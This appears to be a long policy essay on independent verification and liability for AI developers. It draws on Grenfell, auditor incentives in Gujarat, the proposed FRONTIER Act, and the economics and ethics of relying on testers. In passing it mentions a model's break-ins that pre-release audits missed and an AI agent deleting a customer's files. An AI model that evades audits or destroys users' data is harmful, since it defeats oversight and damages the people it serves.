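In June 2017 a fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through cladding and insulation that contractors had added during a refurbishment. In its final report, published in September 2024, the public inquiry blamed "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold these products, and criticised the bodies that tested and certified them.

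The cladding was Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE, which has a plastic core between two thin sheets of aluminium. Builders could rivet it on as flat panels or fold it into hollow trays called cassettes, the form used at Grenfell. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for 'systematic dishonesty' by inquiry report* reports that Arconic's own test data from early 2005 showed how dangerously the cassettes burned. Arconic did not give these results to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), whose certificates builders widely trusted. In January 2008, the BBA issued a certificate with a fire rating based on the riveted panels.

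According to Inside Housing, Arconic's UK sales manager learned in February 2014 that nobody should rely on the European fire rating in the certificate. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* records that on 23 April Arconic sent the certificate to Harley, the cladding contractor, to support using its panels on the tower. Harley forwarded it to the main contractor and the architects.

Most of the insulation was RS5000, made by Celotex. To sell it for tall buildings, Celotex had to build a large section of wall and show that a fire at the bottom wouldn't spread too far. The first attempt, in early 2014, failed. For the second, Celotex added fire-resistant boards near the temperature sensors, and the wall passed. Neither the test report nor the early marketing mentioned the boards. The laboratory that ran the tests belonged to the Building Research Establishment, a former government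 body that had become a private company. The inquiry, as quoted in the NZ Herald, found that the Building Research Establishment "was complicit in that strategy".

A third company, Kingspan, had for years sold its K15 insulation for tall buildings based on a 2005 test of an older version. In *What has the Grenfell report concluded about Kingspan and the construction industry?*, Fox and O'Reilly report Kingspan's response that K15 made up only 5% of the insulation in Grenfell Tower and that builders used it without the company's knowledge.

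The inquiry considered the BBA incompetent rather than corrupt. The BBA depended on manufacturers for its income and had not managed the conflict between keeping them as customers and examining their products rigorously. The inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator take over certification, that certificates include all the test results behind them, and that manufacturers hand over a product's full testing history.

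The full test history matters because a maker that can keep trying will often get a pass eventually. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a dangerous product has a 20% chance of passing any one test. If its maker can try five times and publish only the best result, it has a 67% chance of having a pass to show customers (1 − 0.8^5). An AI developer can try far more than five times, because rerunning a test on a slightly different version of a model costs little. A judge weighing a clean evaluation would want to know how many others the developer ran.

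### An experiment with auditors' pay in Gujarat

Three scandals are weak evidence on whether testers misbehave because of who pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a study of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Some factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

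The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose 233 for new rules and left the other 240 with the old system. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, instead of letting the plant pick one. They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements. Independent engineers then returned to a random selection of plants and repeated some of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

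Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report illegal pollution as legal. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly only under the new one. This suggests that the incentives made the difference, since the people and equipment were the same.

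The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The worst polluters cut their emissions the most. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator could shut them down.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the re-checks or the central payment. Pollution is also easier to audit than an AI model. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a known limit. A second evaluator could repeat a particular hacking test on a model, but might reasonably disagree with the first about whether the model's overall risk was acceptable. The results are still good evidence that a tester chosen and paid by the company will shade its findings, and that a government can reduce the problem. Gujarat's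 regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, a month after releasing their draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the House referred it to two committees, where it was still pending in September.

The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Department of Commerce. The requirement would apply to developers that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes this approach because the law would not have to contain technical standards that soon go out of date.

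The IVO would have a harder job than TÜV had. It would have to judge whether a company's framework and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as making the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill uses the same threshold for a catastrophe as the state laws. A separate yearly audit, which would also apply to somewhat smaller developers, would check whether a company followed its own framework.

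At least every six months, the IVO would have to send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. Under a similar rule for British building products, an official would have received the result of Celotex's failed test. If the IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report that within seven days. It would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce about a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

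The bill is weaker on incentives than the Gujarat rules. The developer apparently chooses its IVO and pays the fee, since the bill requires it to "retain" one and sets up no central fund. For the yearly audit, the bill bans financial ties and result-based fees, as Illinois does. It doesn't repeat those bans for IVOs, but leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations that the department would have to write within 180 days. The department could order a further assessment to check an IVO's findings, like the engineers' return visits, but it would not have to do this regularly or at random.

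The bill contains no express protection from lawsuits for developers. It would displace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports where they concern catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets. General laws, including ordinary negligence and product liability law, should survive. A developer might still argue, as Medtronic did successfully in *Riegel*, that a jury verdict about its testing is a state "requirement" that federal law displaces. The exception for general laws makes this a weak argument, and Congress could rule it out by adding a sentence that preserves tort suits. The bill also doesn't set how much weight a favourable IVO report carries, so most American courts would presumably treat it as evidence for the jury.

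### Immunity for the verifier

Under section 5(q) of the bill, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, with one exception. People who were seriously injured, or the families of those who died, could sue in federal court if the IVO's wilful misconduct caused the harm. They would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one, which only requires a claim to be more likely true than not.

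The FRONTIER Act borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other medical products in a public health emergency. An IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. Recklessness isn't enough. An IVO that followed the bill's requirements and the department's rules would automatically be cleared of wilful misconduct. The plaintiff also couldn't demand the IVO's documents until a judge had considered any motion to dismiss, although those documents may be the only proof of what the IVO knew. The emergency law set up a fund for people injured by the products it covers, but the bill has no equivalent.

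Because the exception covers only death and serious physical injury, a hospital chain that lost $2 billion of equipment and data in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had taken a bribe. But the immunity applies only to catastrophes, so if a model injured three people, they could try to sue the IVO under ordinary state law.

The main argument for this immunity is that nobody competent would take the job without it. Suppose (again with invented figures) that an IVO earns $20 million a year from a developer and has $50 million in assets, and that the model later causes $10 billion of damage. If a jury put only 5% of the blame on the IVO, the IVO would owe $500 million, ten times its assets. Insurers might refuse to cover that risk. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), Judge Benjamin Cardozo limited accountants' duties to strangers because he feared "liability in an indeterminate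 amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." An IVO would face a similar problem, and it could be liable for deaths as well as financial losses.

Under this bill, the largest developers wouldn't need an IVO until a year after the department licensed the first one with room for clients, so the requirement would never begin if nobody applied for a license. Without immunity, the firms most willing to apply might be small ones with few assets, which could simply go bankrupt after a disaster. Fear of lawsuits could also lead an IVO to hedge every finding so heavily that its reports would be useless to the government.

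However, testers elsewhere have worked without this protection. American courts have let people sue private certifiers for carelessness since at least the 1960s. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a woman who slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because the shoes carried the magazine's seal of approval. TÜV still certifies medical devices after years of litigation over PIP. The survival of these testers suggests that Congress could try something short of near-total immunity, though none of them faced losses on the scale of an AI catastrophe, and IVOs might not accept full liability. German law, for example, caps an auditor's liability to a listed client at €16 million for ordinary negligence. An IVO with a cap, perhaps backed by compulsory insurance, would still have money at stake.

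The stronger objection is that wilful misconduct is rare, and people should worry about carelessness instead. TÜV's auditors failed to notice that PIP had made 20,000 implants without buying any gel, but nobody showed that they wanted the fraud to succeed. The BBA was incompetent. If section 5(q) had protected either body, its victims would have recovered nothing from it. Only the laboratory that tested Celotex's insulation comes close to meeting the definition of wilful misconduct, and a plaintiff would have struggled to prove that it had acted for a wrongful purpose.

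The sponsors' summary does not mention the immunity. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, welcomed the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases and called for verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under section 5(q), verifiers would be accountable for a catastrophe almost entirely through their licences.

### Whether losing a licence is enough

The threat to the licence is serious on paper. The Department of Commerce would have to revoke it if the IVO had submitted a misleading plan, lost its independence from the AI industry or let its methods become obsolete. It would also have to do so if a model the IVO had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer had ignored it. This last rule is stricter than negligence in one respect, because even a careful IVO could lose its whole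 business over a mistake. Its exception would also give the IVO a good reason to document the problems it finds.

Officials may hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence because few organisations can evaluate the most capable models, so losing one could leave several developers with no verifier. Regulators had a similar worry about accounting after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and left four large firms to audit most of the world's biggest companies. The bill bans IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting their findings but sets no fine for doing so. However, lying to a federal agency is generally a crime under other law.

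The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the number of IVOs and their independence from the industry. These reports could catch gradual problems that no individual licensing decision would reveal, such as IVOs depending on a single developer for most of their income. But the office can only make recommendations, and a yearly report on the whole market is unlikely to detect one careless assessment.

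None of these safeguards compensates anyone who is hurt. Supporters can reply that victims should sue the developer, which made the model and earned the revenue. That would fully compensate victims only if the developer can afford the damages and has to pay all of them. But some states make each defendant pay only for its own share of the blame, and some of those let a jury assign a share to somebody who can't be sued. A developer there could tell the jury that it had relied on a federally licensed expert. If a victim lost $10 million and the jury put 30% of the blame on the IVO, she would collect $7 million from the developer and couldn't recover the other $3 million. The FRONTIER Act doesn't prevent this, so immunity meant for the verifier could also reduce what the developer pays.

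## Whether legal protection makes companies less careful

The FRONTIER Act would shield verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so if the fear of being sued made anyone more careful, it would mainly be the developer. Supporters of protecting developers doubt that this fear improves safety much. Opponents expect that a developer nobody can sue will do only what the test requires. Economists have modelled the problem since the 1980s, and they have data on aircraft, medical devices and drugs, but none on AI.

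### A safeguard that the test does not require

Suppose a model has passed its required test, and a further safeguard would cost the developer $2 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5% (these figures are invented). The safeguard would prevent $5 million of harm on average (0.5% × $1 billion), so it is well worth buying. Whether the developer buys it depends on how much of that $5 million the developer would otherwise have to pay.

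| Legal rule and what the developer can pay | Expected damages the safeguard saves the developer | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability, can pay everything | $5 million | Yes |
| Presumption that halves victims' chance of recovery, can pay everything | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Immunity | Nothing | No |
| Full liability, can pay only $300 million | $1.5 million | No |
| The same presumption, can pay only $300 million | $0.75 million | No |

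The developer buys the safeguard if the victims' chance of recovery, multiplied by the amount the developer can pay, is more than $400 million. A presumption that cut the victims' chance to 30% would therefore stop even a rich developer from buying it. A company that can't pay the full damages is called judgment-proof, and it has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for. Start-ups are the usual example, but any company is judgment-proof if the disaster is large enough.

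The example assumes that the developer knows the probabilities, has no insurance and cares only about its average costs. It also assumes that under full liability, every victim sues and recovers exactly what they lost, whether or not the developer was careless, and that no regulator intervenes after the test.

It also assumes, unrealistically, that the developer would lose no customers, staff or investors after a disaster. A developer that expected to lose more than $400 million of future profit after a disaster would buy the safeguard even with complete immunity. But concern for reputation can't make up for a company's lack of money. If the whole business is worth $300 million, that is the most it can lose, whether to victims or to departing customers.

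### When regulation and liability work better together

The standard general version of this reasoning comes from Harvard economist Steven Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983, published in final form in 1984). In his model, many parties do something risky, and each can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. Some would do much more harm than others, and each knows how much it would do. The regulator knows only how harm is distributed across the parties, so it has to set one standard for all of them.

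The socially best level of spending on safety is the *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm. A party that faces only the threat of lawsuits minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the most the party can pay. If *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, the party spends too little. Regulation avoids this problem, but a single standard requires too much spending from the safest parties and too little from the most dangerous.

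Shavell gives an example in which the possible harm ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. A regulator acting alone should make everyone spend $86.12 on care. If victims sue 90% of the time and each party can pay up to $80,000, liability alone works better than regulation alone, and using both works better still. With both in place, the regulator should lower its standard to $70, because the threat of lawsuits already makes all but the safest parties spend more than that. But if victims sue only half the time and parties can pay only $60,000, the threat is too weak to make anyone exceed the regulator's standard, so the best standard is again $86.12 and liability adds no benefit.

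Liability alone is enough if every victim sues and every liable party can pay. If lawsuits are a weak threat, safety has to depend entirely on regulation. Between these extremes, each makes up for some of the other's failings.

The model also shows how a legislature can increase accidents by making a minimum standard a complete defence. If it did this with the $70 standard in the first case, the most dangerous parties, which had been spending about $89 for fear of lawsuits, would cut their spending to $70. By the formula behind Shavell's figures, their accidents would become more than six times as likely. The regulator could undo much of the damage by raising its standard to $86.12, so a legislature that wants to protect companies that pass should first make the test harder. That would be difficult for AI models, whose developers mostly set their own thresholds.

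### Uncertainty about how much care is enough

Shavell's reason for combining liability with safety regulation is that companies avoid paying some of the damages. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987; final version 1990) gives another reason, which is that companies can't be sure how much care a court will demand. In its model, every victim sues and every company can pay, but liability depends on negligence.

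Extra care then makes an accident less likely, and it also makes a court less likely to find the company careless if one happens anyway. Suppose the developer from the first example has enough money to pay damages in full, and a court would find it negligent 90% of the time without the safeguard and 10% of the time with it. Buying the safeguard cuts its expected damages from $9 million to $0.5 million, so it would pay up to $8.5 million for something that prevents only $5 million of harm.

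If courts are harder to predict, the safeguard might lower the chance of a negligence finding only from 60% to 50%. Expected damages then fall from $6 million to $2.5 million, a saving of $3.5 million, so the developer would refuse to pay $4 million for the same safeguard. Kolstad and colleagues prove that, in general, a little uncertainty makes companies too careful and a lot makes them not careful enough. They suggest car accidents as a field with little uncertainty and genetic engineering, then new, as one with a great deal, and AI surely has a great deal too.

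*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* argues that a safety standard helps when uncertainty is large, because the company knows that no court will accept less. The standard should still be lower than the ideal level of care, since the fear of lawsuits will push companies to exceed the standard. But if companies already overreact to lawsuits, adding a standard makes things worse. In a comment on the paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the argument needed one more assumption, which they considered mild.

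This result partly supports both sides. Ball and others who want predictable rules are right that uncertainty can distort what companies do, and in a new field a clear standard can make them more careful. But in the model, a court may demand more care than the standard requires. If meeting the standard ended the case, companies would have no legal reason to exceed a level the regulator had deliberately set too low.

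### Small aircraft after 1994

The best-known evidence that less liability can mean fewer accidents comes from small aircraft. In 1994, after lawsuits had helped drive Cessna and other American manufacturers out of the business, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act. The act barred most product liability claims against the makers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft was 18 years old. Cessna's lawyer estimated in 1997 that the number of new suits had fallen by more than half.

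In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok tracked accidents from 1982 to 2003 among 20,000 aircraft sampled from the federal registry. Moral hazard means taking less care because somebody else bears the loss. The study compared aircraft over and under 18 years old, before and after the Act, and adjusted for age, model and year of manufacture. Losing the right to sue was associated with an 11% fall in the chance of an accident, from about 7.4 per 1,000 aircraft a year to 6.6.

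Helland and Tabarrok also found a fall of almost the same size when they looked only at the years after the Act, as individual aircraft turned 18. The effect disappeared when they pretended the Act had passed in 1987, as it should have. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft showed a fall of 15%, but that could have been chance. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's own summary of the published version, puts the main estimate at 13.6%.

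Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful. They retired more of their old aircraft and flew much less at night. Helland and Tabarrok also looked at accidents that investigators blamed only on the weather, since the pilot's precautions probably had little to do with those crashes. Among these pilots, habits such as wearing seat belts and filing flight plans had become more common.

But the manufacturers had built these aircraft at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them. Helland and Tabarrok chose the case because this let them measure customers' behaviour separately. Their result therefore can't show whether manufacturers take less care when nobody can sue them. Manufacturers were still liable for new aircraft for 18 years. Congress also preserved the right to sue for people on the ground, who have no control over whether an aircraft flies at night.

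In AI, the study applies most closely to business customers. A hospital that couldn't sue a chatbot's developer might check the chatbot's advice more carefully, which is roughly what the RISE Act's sponsors hope doctors will do. The study applies less well to patients, who have much less control over the outcome than pilots do.

Liability can also reduce safety by keeping old products in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and blame this increase for a 90% fall in sales of new small aircraft. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers also turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Sales could have fallen for other reasons, including the recession of the early 1980s, so the estimate depends on how much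 of the decline was due to lawsuits.

### What lawsuits did to medical devices

The clearest case of liability suppressing new products involved suppliers of materials. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants and had far more money than Vitek. Other large suppliers then became reluctant to sell to implant makers of any kind, since these sales brought in little revenue and carried a lot of legal risk.

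Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which were at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from having fewer faulty implants. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later.

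This is good evidence for protecting a supplier whose customer makes the dangerous choices. Galasso and Luo mention that the same thing could happen in AI, because start-ups may go bankrupt and leave victims to sue a large supplier. Ball's example of Manus, the AI agent that ran on Anthropic's models, fits this pattern. But DuPont sold a general-purpose plastic, while an AI developer decides how its model behaves and can change it after the sale, so the 1998 exemption would suit a company that rents out computing power better than one that trains the model.

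When patients sue the device maker itself, the effects look milder. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit over a type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product of that type. The lawsuits lasted seven years on average, and applications recovered soon after they ended. Patenting didn't fall, and the company's other product lines didn't suffer.

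The devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits also appeared safer. They had fewer reports of death and injury, and those reports made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Companies filed more safety patents during the lawsuits. However, Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so some of the improvement could reflect lower sales or doctors not using the devices on their sickest patients. The patent evidence is more convincing because it doesn't depend on usage.

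### Devices after *Riegel*

The *Riegel* decision of 2008 gave legal protection to devices that had passed the FDA's full review, which let researchers study the effects of that protection. Galasso and Luo found that mass lawsuits over these devices became less common relative to lawsuits over high-risk devices that had taken the FDA's quicker route.

Manufacturers seem to have responded to the legal protection. Elissa Gentry and Benjamin McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that after *Riegel*, full approvals rose more in high-risk product categories than in low-risk ones. A critic of immunity would suspect that companies were selling riskier devices because they no longer feared lawsuits. A supporter could answer that patients were getting useful devices that lawsuits had kept off the market, or that companies were accepting a tougher review to earn the protection.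 Approval counts don't show how many patients the new devices harmed or helped, so they aren't enough to tell which side is right.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers (2025) studied nearly the reverse change, in which the FDA relaxed its review of some established types of device. Innovation increased and procedures became cheaper. Severe injuries and deaths did not rise, and they fell for mature technologies and where companies faced more liability. Rogers thinks technical standards and the fear of lawsuits partly made up for the looser review.

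If Rogers is right, liability makes device companies more careful, and removing both the review and the lawsuits would be riskier than removing either one alone. But the FDA chose device types that doctors already understood well, so the result is weak evidence about a product as new as a frontier model.

### Michigan's drug immunity

Michigan went further than any other state in making federal approval a complete defence. Under a 1995 law, nobody could win a product liability suit over a drug that the FDA had approved and the company sold with the approved label. The law made exceptions for companies that had bribed officials or withheld information that would have changed the FDA's decision.

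The exception for withheld information was hard to use. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that a patient could rely on it only if the FDA itself had found that the company deceived it. Another appeals court disagreed two years later, in a case brought by Michigan residents who had taken Rezulin, a diabetes drug withdrawn over liver damage. The Supreme Court split four to four in 2008, leaving the disagreement unresolved. When Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over Vioxx, a painkiller linked to heart attacks, the Michigan law shut out nearly all of the state's patients. Legislators repealed the immunity in 2023, effective February 2024.

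Michigan's nearly three decades of immunity for drug makers had an obvious effect on compensation, but the effect on how careful companies were was probably too small to measure. A company sells the same pill with the same label in every state, and Michigan has about 3% of the American population. Merck still had to worry about lawsuits from the other 97%, so there is no reason to expect that Vioxx was more dangerous in Michigan.

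A liability shield for AI in a single state would work in much the same way. Had Illinois passed SB 3444, its residents would have given up their claims, but developers would still have faced lawsuits in other states and would hardly have built a more careless model just for Illinois. An immunity passed by Congress would remove the pressure of lawsuits nationwide.

### When customers and regulators already demand safety

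In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky argued that for many widely sold products, lawsuits may not be worth their cost. A company whose products hurt people loses customers, and regulators already require many safety features, so liability may add little. They cited studies in which greater liability had not clearly made products such as small aircraft safer. Victims often have insurance for their medical bills, and Polinsky and Shavell estimated that each dollar a victim receives through the courts costs more than a dollar in legal expenses.

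This argument for protection is better than most made for the AI bills because it compares the benefits of lawsuits with their costs. Under this argument, liability matters least for products with well-informed buyers and a strong regulator. Volkswagen's diesel cars met neither condition, since buyers couldn't detect the extra pollution and regulators missed it for years.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument doesn't fit frontier models well either. A business will stop paying for an AI agent that deletes its files, so developers quickly lose sales over some failures. But customers have little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help someone attack strangers. Regulation is also weak, since developers don't need approval from any American agency before releasing a model. The argument would be much stronger if Congress created a regulator with the power to block unsafe models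 and the staff to test them.

### Disasters too rare to count

Helland and Tabarrok could detect an 11% change because small aircraft had about 1,800 accidents a year in their data. Nobody can measure whether a liability rule changes the chance of a kind of AI catastrophe that has never happened, so the argument about the largest harms has to rest mainly on theoretical models.

Suppose (again with invented figures) that a developer could pay at most $50 billion, and that a safeguard would halve a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The safeguard would prevent $50 million of harm on average but save the developer only $2.5 million in damages. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives the developer 5% of the incentive it should have. Immunity would take away little deterrence, but it would cost the victims $50 billion if the disaster happened. Shavell's model relies on regulation in this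 situation. Compulsory insurance could strengthen the incentive, but only up to the amount insured.

The same developer could pay in full for a $1 billion disaster, so immunity would remove the whole incentive that liability creates. The shield in SB 3444 began at about this size, so it would have covered many disasters that the biggest developers could afford to pay for, where the threat of a lawsuit still deters carelessness. To limit liability only where it deters least, a legislature would have to start the shield at a much higher figure that depended on the developer's wealth.

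Shavell's basic model also assumes that each company knows how much harm it could do. The Mythos 5 break-ins showed that even a developer that tests a good deal can underestimate the danger. In an extended version of the model, companies that underestimate a risk take too little care even if they expect to pay for all the harm. A regulator can correct this if it knows something they don't. An AI regulator would probably have to run its own tests or compare results from several developers, because a regulator that sees only one company's results is likely to share that company's mistakes.

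## Whether moral responsibility can move from maker to tester

A legislature's decision that a company owes nothing after an accident doesn't settle whether the company deserves blame. Suppose again that an electric heater passes its safety test, falls onto a rug that jams the cut-out switch, and burns a tenant. The maker will probably argue that an expert laboratory found the heater safe, and sometimes this is a good defence.

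### When relying on a tester is a good excuse

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) sets two criteria for personal responsibility. The person must have helped cause the harm, and must have acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. The heater maker meets the first, because there would have been no fire if it hadn't sold the heater. Nobody forced it to sell, so its excuse has to be that it didn't know a rug could jam the switch.

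Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate, as when an executive arranges not to hear bad news, or negligent, as when the executive fails to find out something the job required. A maker can answer the charge of negligence by pointing to a passed test. A company with 20 employees can hardly do better than send its heater to professional testers, who have the equipment, have seen many other designs fail, and don't profit from the sale. If they examined the switch and reported no danger, the maker had good reason to believe there was none.

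Relying on the laboratory may also be the more conscientious choice. The maker's staff want the heater to pass, so a company that trusted its own engineers over the laboratory would probably sell more dangerous heaters. If the laboratory did its job badly, it is to blame for that. But the maker can be excused even if nobody else is at fault, since there may be no competent person who would have thought of the rug.

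### What the maker still decides

The laboratory tested only whether the power cut off when the heater tipped over on a hard floor. The maker delegated that measurement but kept the decisions about whether to sell the heater to people who would put it in carpeted bedrooms and what to warn them about.

Neither keeping the decision to sell nor profiting from it proves that the maker was at fault, since careful companies do both. Profit is a better argument about who should bear the loss. If neither the maker nor the tenant did anything wrong, it seems fairer for the company that earned money from the heater to pay. Profit also gives the maker a motive to believe a favourable result too easily, so the maker should be more suspicious of one than a disinterested person would be.

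The maker's knowledge weakens the excuse more directly. Its engineers designed the switch, rejected the alternatives and read the customers' complaints, while the laboratory may have had one heater for a few days. If the engineers knew about the problem with rugs, the company can't use the certificate to claim ignorance. Thompson would go further and hold an executive responsible for failing to expect the general kind of mistake that occurred. For example, a competent executive should expect staff who are under pressure to finish quickly to cut corners on safety. Similarly, a company that knows the test uses a hard floor and that its customers have carpets should expect trouble on carpets.

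Makers also often help to set the test. If the heater company lobbied for testing on a hard floor, it can't present that choice as independent expert advice. The company also still controls the product after the test. Passing may excuse its ignorance on the day of the sale, but once three customers have written in about scorched rugs, it knows something the laboratory didn't. The excuse should expire especially quickly for AI developers, who can watch how people use a model and change it after release.

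A company might add that a competitor would have sold a similar heater anyway. Thompson objects that every competitor could make the same excuse. If it excused one of them, it would excuse them all, and nobody would be responsible.

### What honest reliance requires

A pass should excuse a maker only if it gave the maker good reason to think the product was safe from the danger that later hurt somebody. That requires at least five things:

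1. The maker told the tester everything it knew about the danger, including any failed tests.
2. The tester was competent, and the maker neither picked it for leniency nor put pressure on it.
3. The test covered the danger, in conditions close to those of ordinary use.
4. The product on sale matched the one that passed.
5. The maker kept watching after the sale and acted on what it learned.

Thompson would likewise require anyone who oversees an organisation to be independent and knowledgeable, and he admits that the two requirements can conflict. Overseers learn a lot from friendships with insiders, but those friendships make it harder to judge the insiders strictly. A maker can avoid exploiting this conflict, though not remove it.

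Two hypothetical companies make heaters with identical switches. The same laboratory passes both heaters, and each later starts a fire on a rug. Engineers at the first company had seen the switch jam on carpet in their workshop, but they sent the laboratory a heater without mentioning the problem. The second company had never seen the switch jam. It gave the laboratory its drawings and complaint records and asked whether a hard-floor test was enough for a heater people would use in bedrooms, and the laboratory said yes.

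The first company has no excuse, because it knew about the danger. The certificate arguably makes its conduct worse, since it used the laboratory's reputation to reassure customers about a fault it had already seen. Arconic did much the same when it withheld its worst fire tests from the body that certified the Grenfell cladding. The laboratory may also be at fault if a competent tester would have tried a carpet, but its carelessness would not make the company any less to blame for its dishonesty.

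The second company has a good excuse for the first fire. It put the right question to a competent laboratory, which got the answer wrong and so bears most of the blame. The company should still compensate the tenant and recall the heaters. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he felt no worse about it than a bystander did. If the second company ignored the complaint and kept selling, it would be to blame for the next fire.

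Developers of frontier AI models would find these conditions hard to meet. A developer that sets its own threshold can rely on an outside evaluator to check whether the model stayed below it, but not whether it was set in the right place. Anthropic also gave developers a clear warning in September 2026, when it explained how its pre-release audits had missed the behaviour behind Mythos 5's break-ins. By Thompson's standard, any developer should now expect a clean audit to miss something serious, so passing one is a weaker excuse than it was a year ago.

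### The problem of many hands

So far this section has treated each company as a single person. In practice dozens of people work on a product and its tests, and each may know only some of the relevant facts. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute in so many ways to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result.

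One of his examples is the oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. BP managers had let engineers use riskier pipes than the company's own standards allowed. Halliburton used a cementing procedure with known flaws. Transocean, which operated the rig, skipped a certification that might have caught the problems. The regulator, which was responsible for both promoting and policing drilling, had granted many exceptions. Each could blame the others, and the damage was out of proportion to anything a single person had done.

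Thompson doesn't think blaming the organisation is enough. That treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally innocent, and any punishment still affects individuals. He recommends describing the failure more precisely. It may be impossible to say who caused an oil spill, but much easier to say who dropped a standard precaution. Similarly, there may be no single answer to who caused the heater fire, but somebody at the first company decided not to tell the laboratory about the carpet.

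Even so, some harm will be left over that nobody in particular can answer for. Thompson proposes naming people in advance to look for defects in how the organisation works and get them fixed. If they don't, it is clear who is to blame. He recognises the irony of adding more people to solve a problem of many hands, but these people have precisely defined duties.

An outside tester can therefore make responsibility clearer or more confused, depending on its contract. If the contract requires it only to "assess the heater", the maker has someone else to blame. If the contract requires it to try the heater on carpet and report any jam, we can tell afterwards who failed.

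Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, credit rating agencies gave their highest rating to securities built from risky mortgages, and banks used those ratings to persuade investors. Some of the agencies' analysts knew that the securities were nearly worthless. An ordinary investor who trusted a top rating had a fair excuse, but a bank that had put the loans together and paid for the rating had a much weaker one.

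### Audit as ritual

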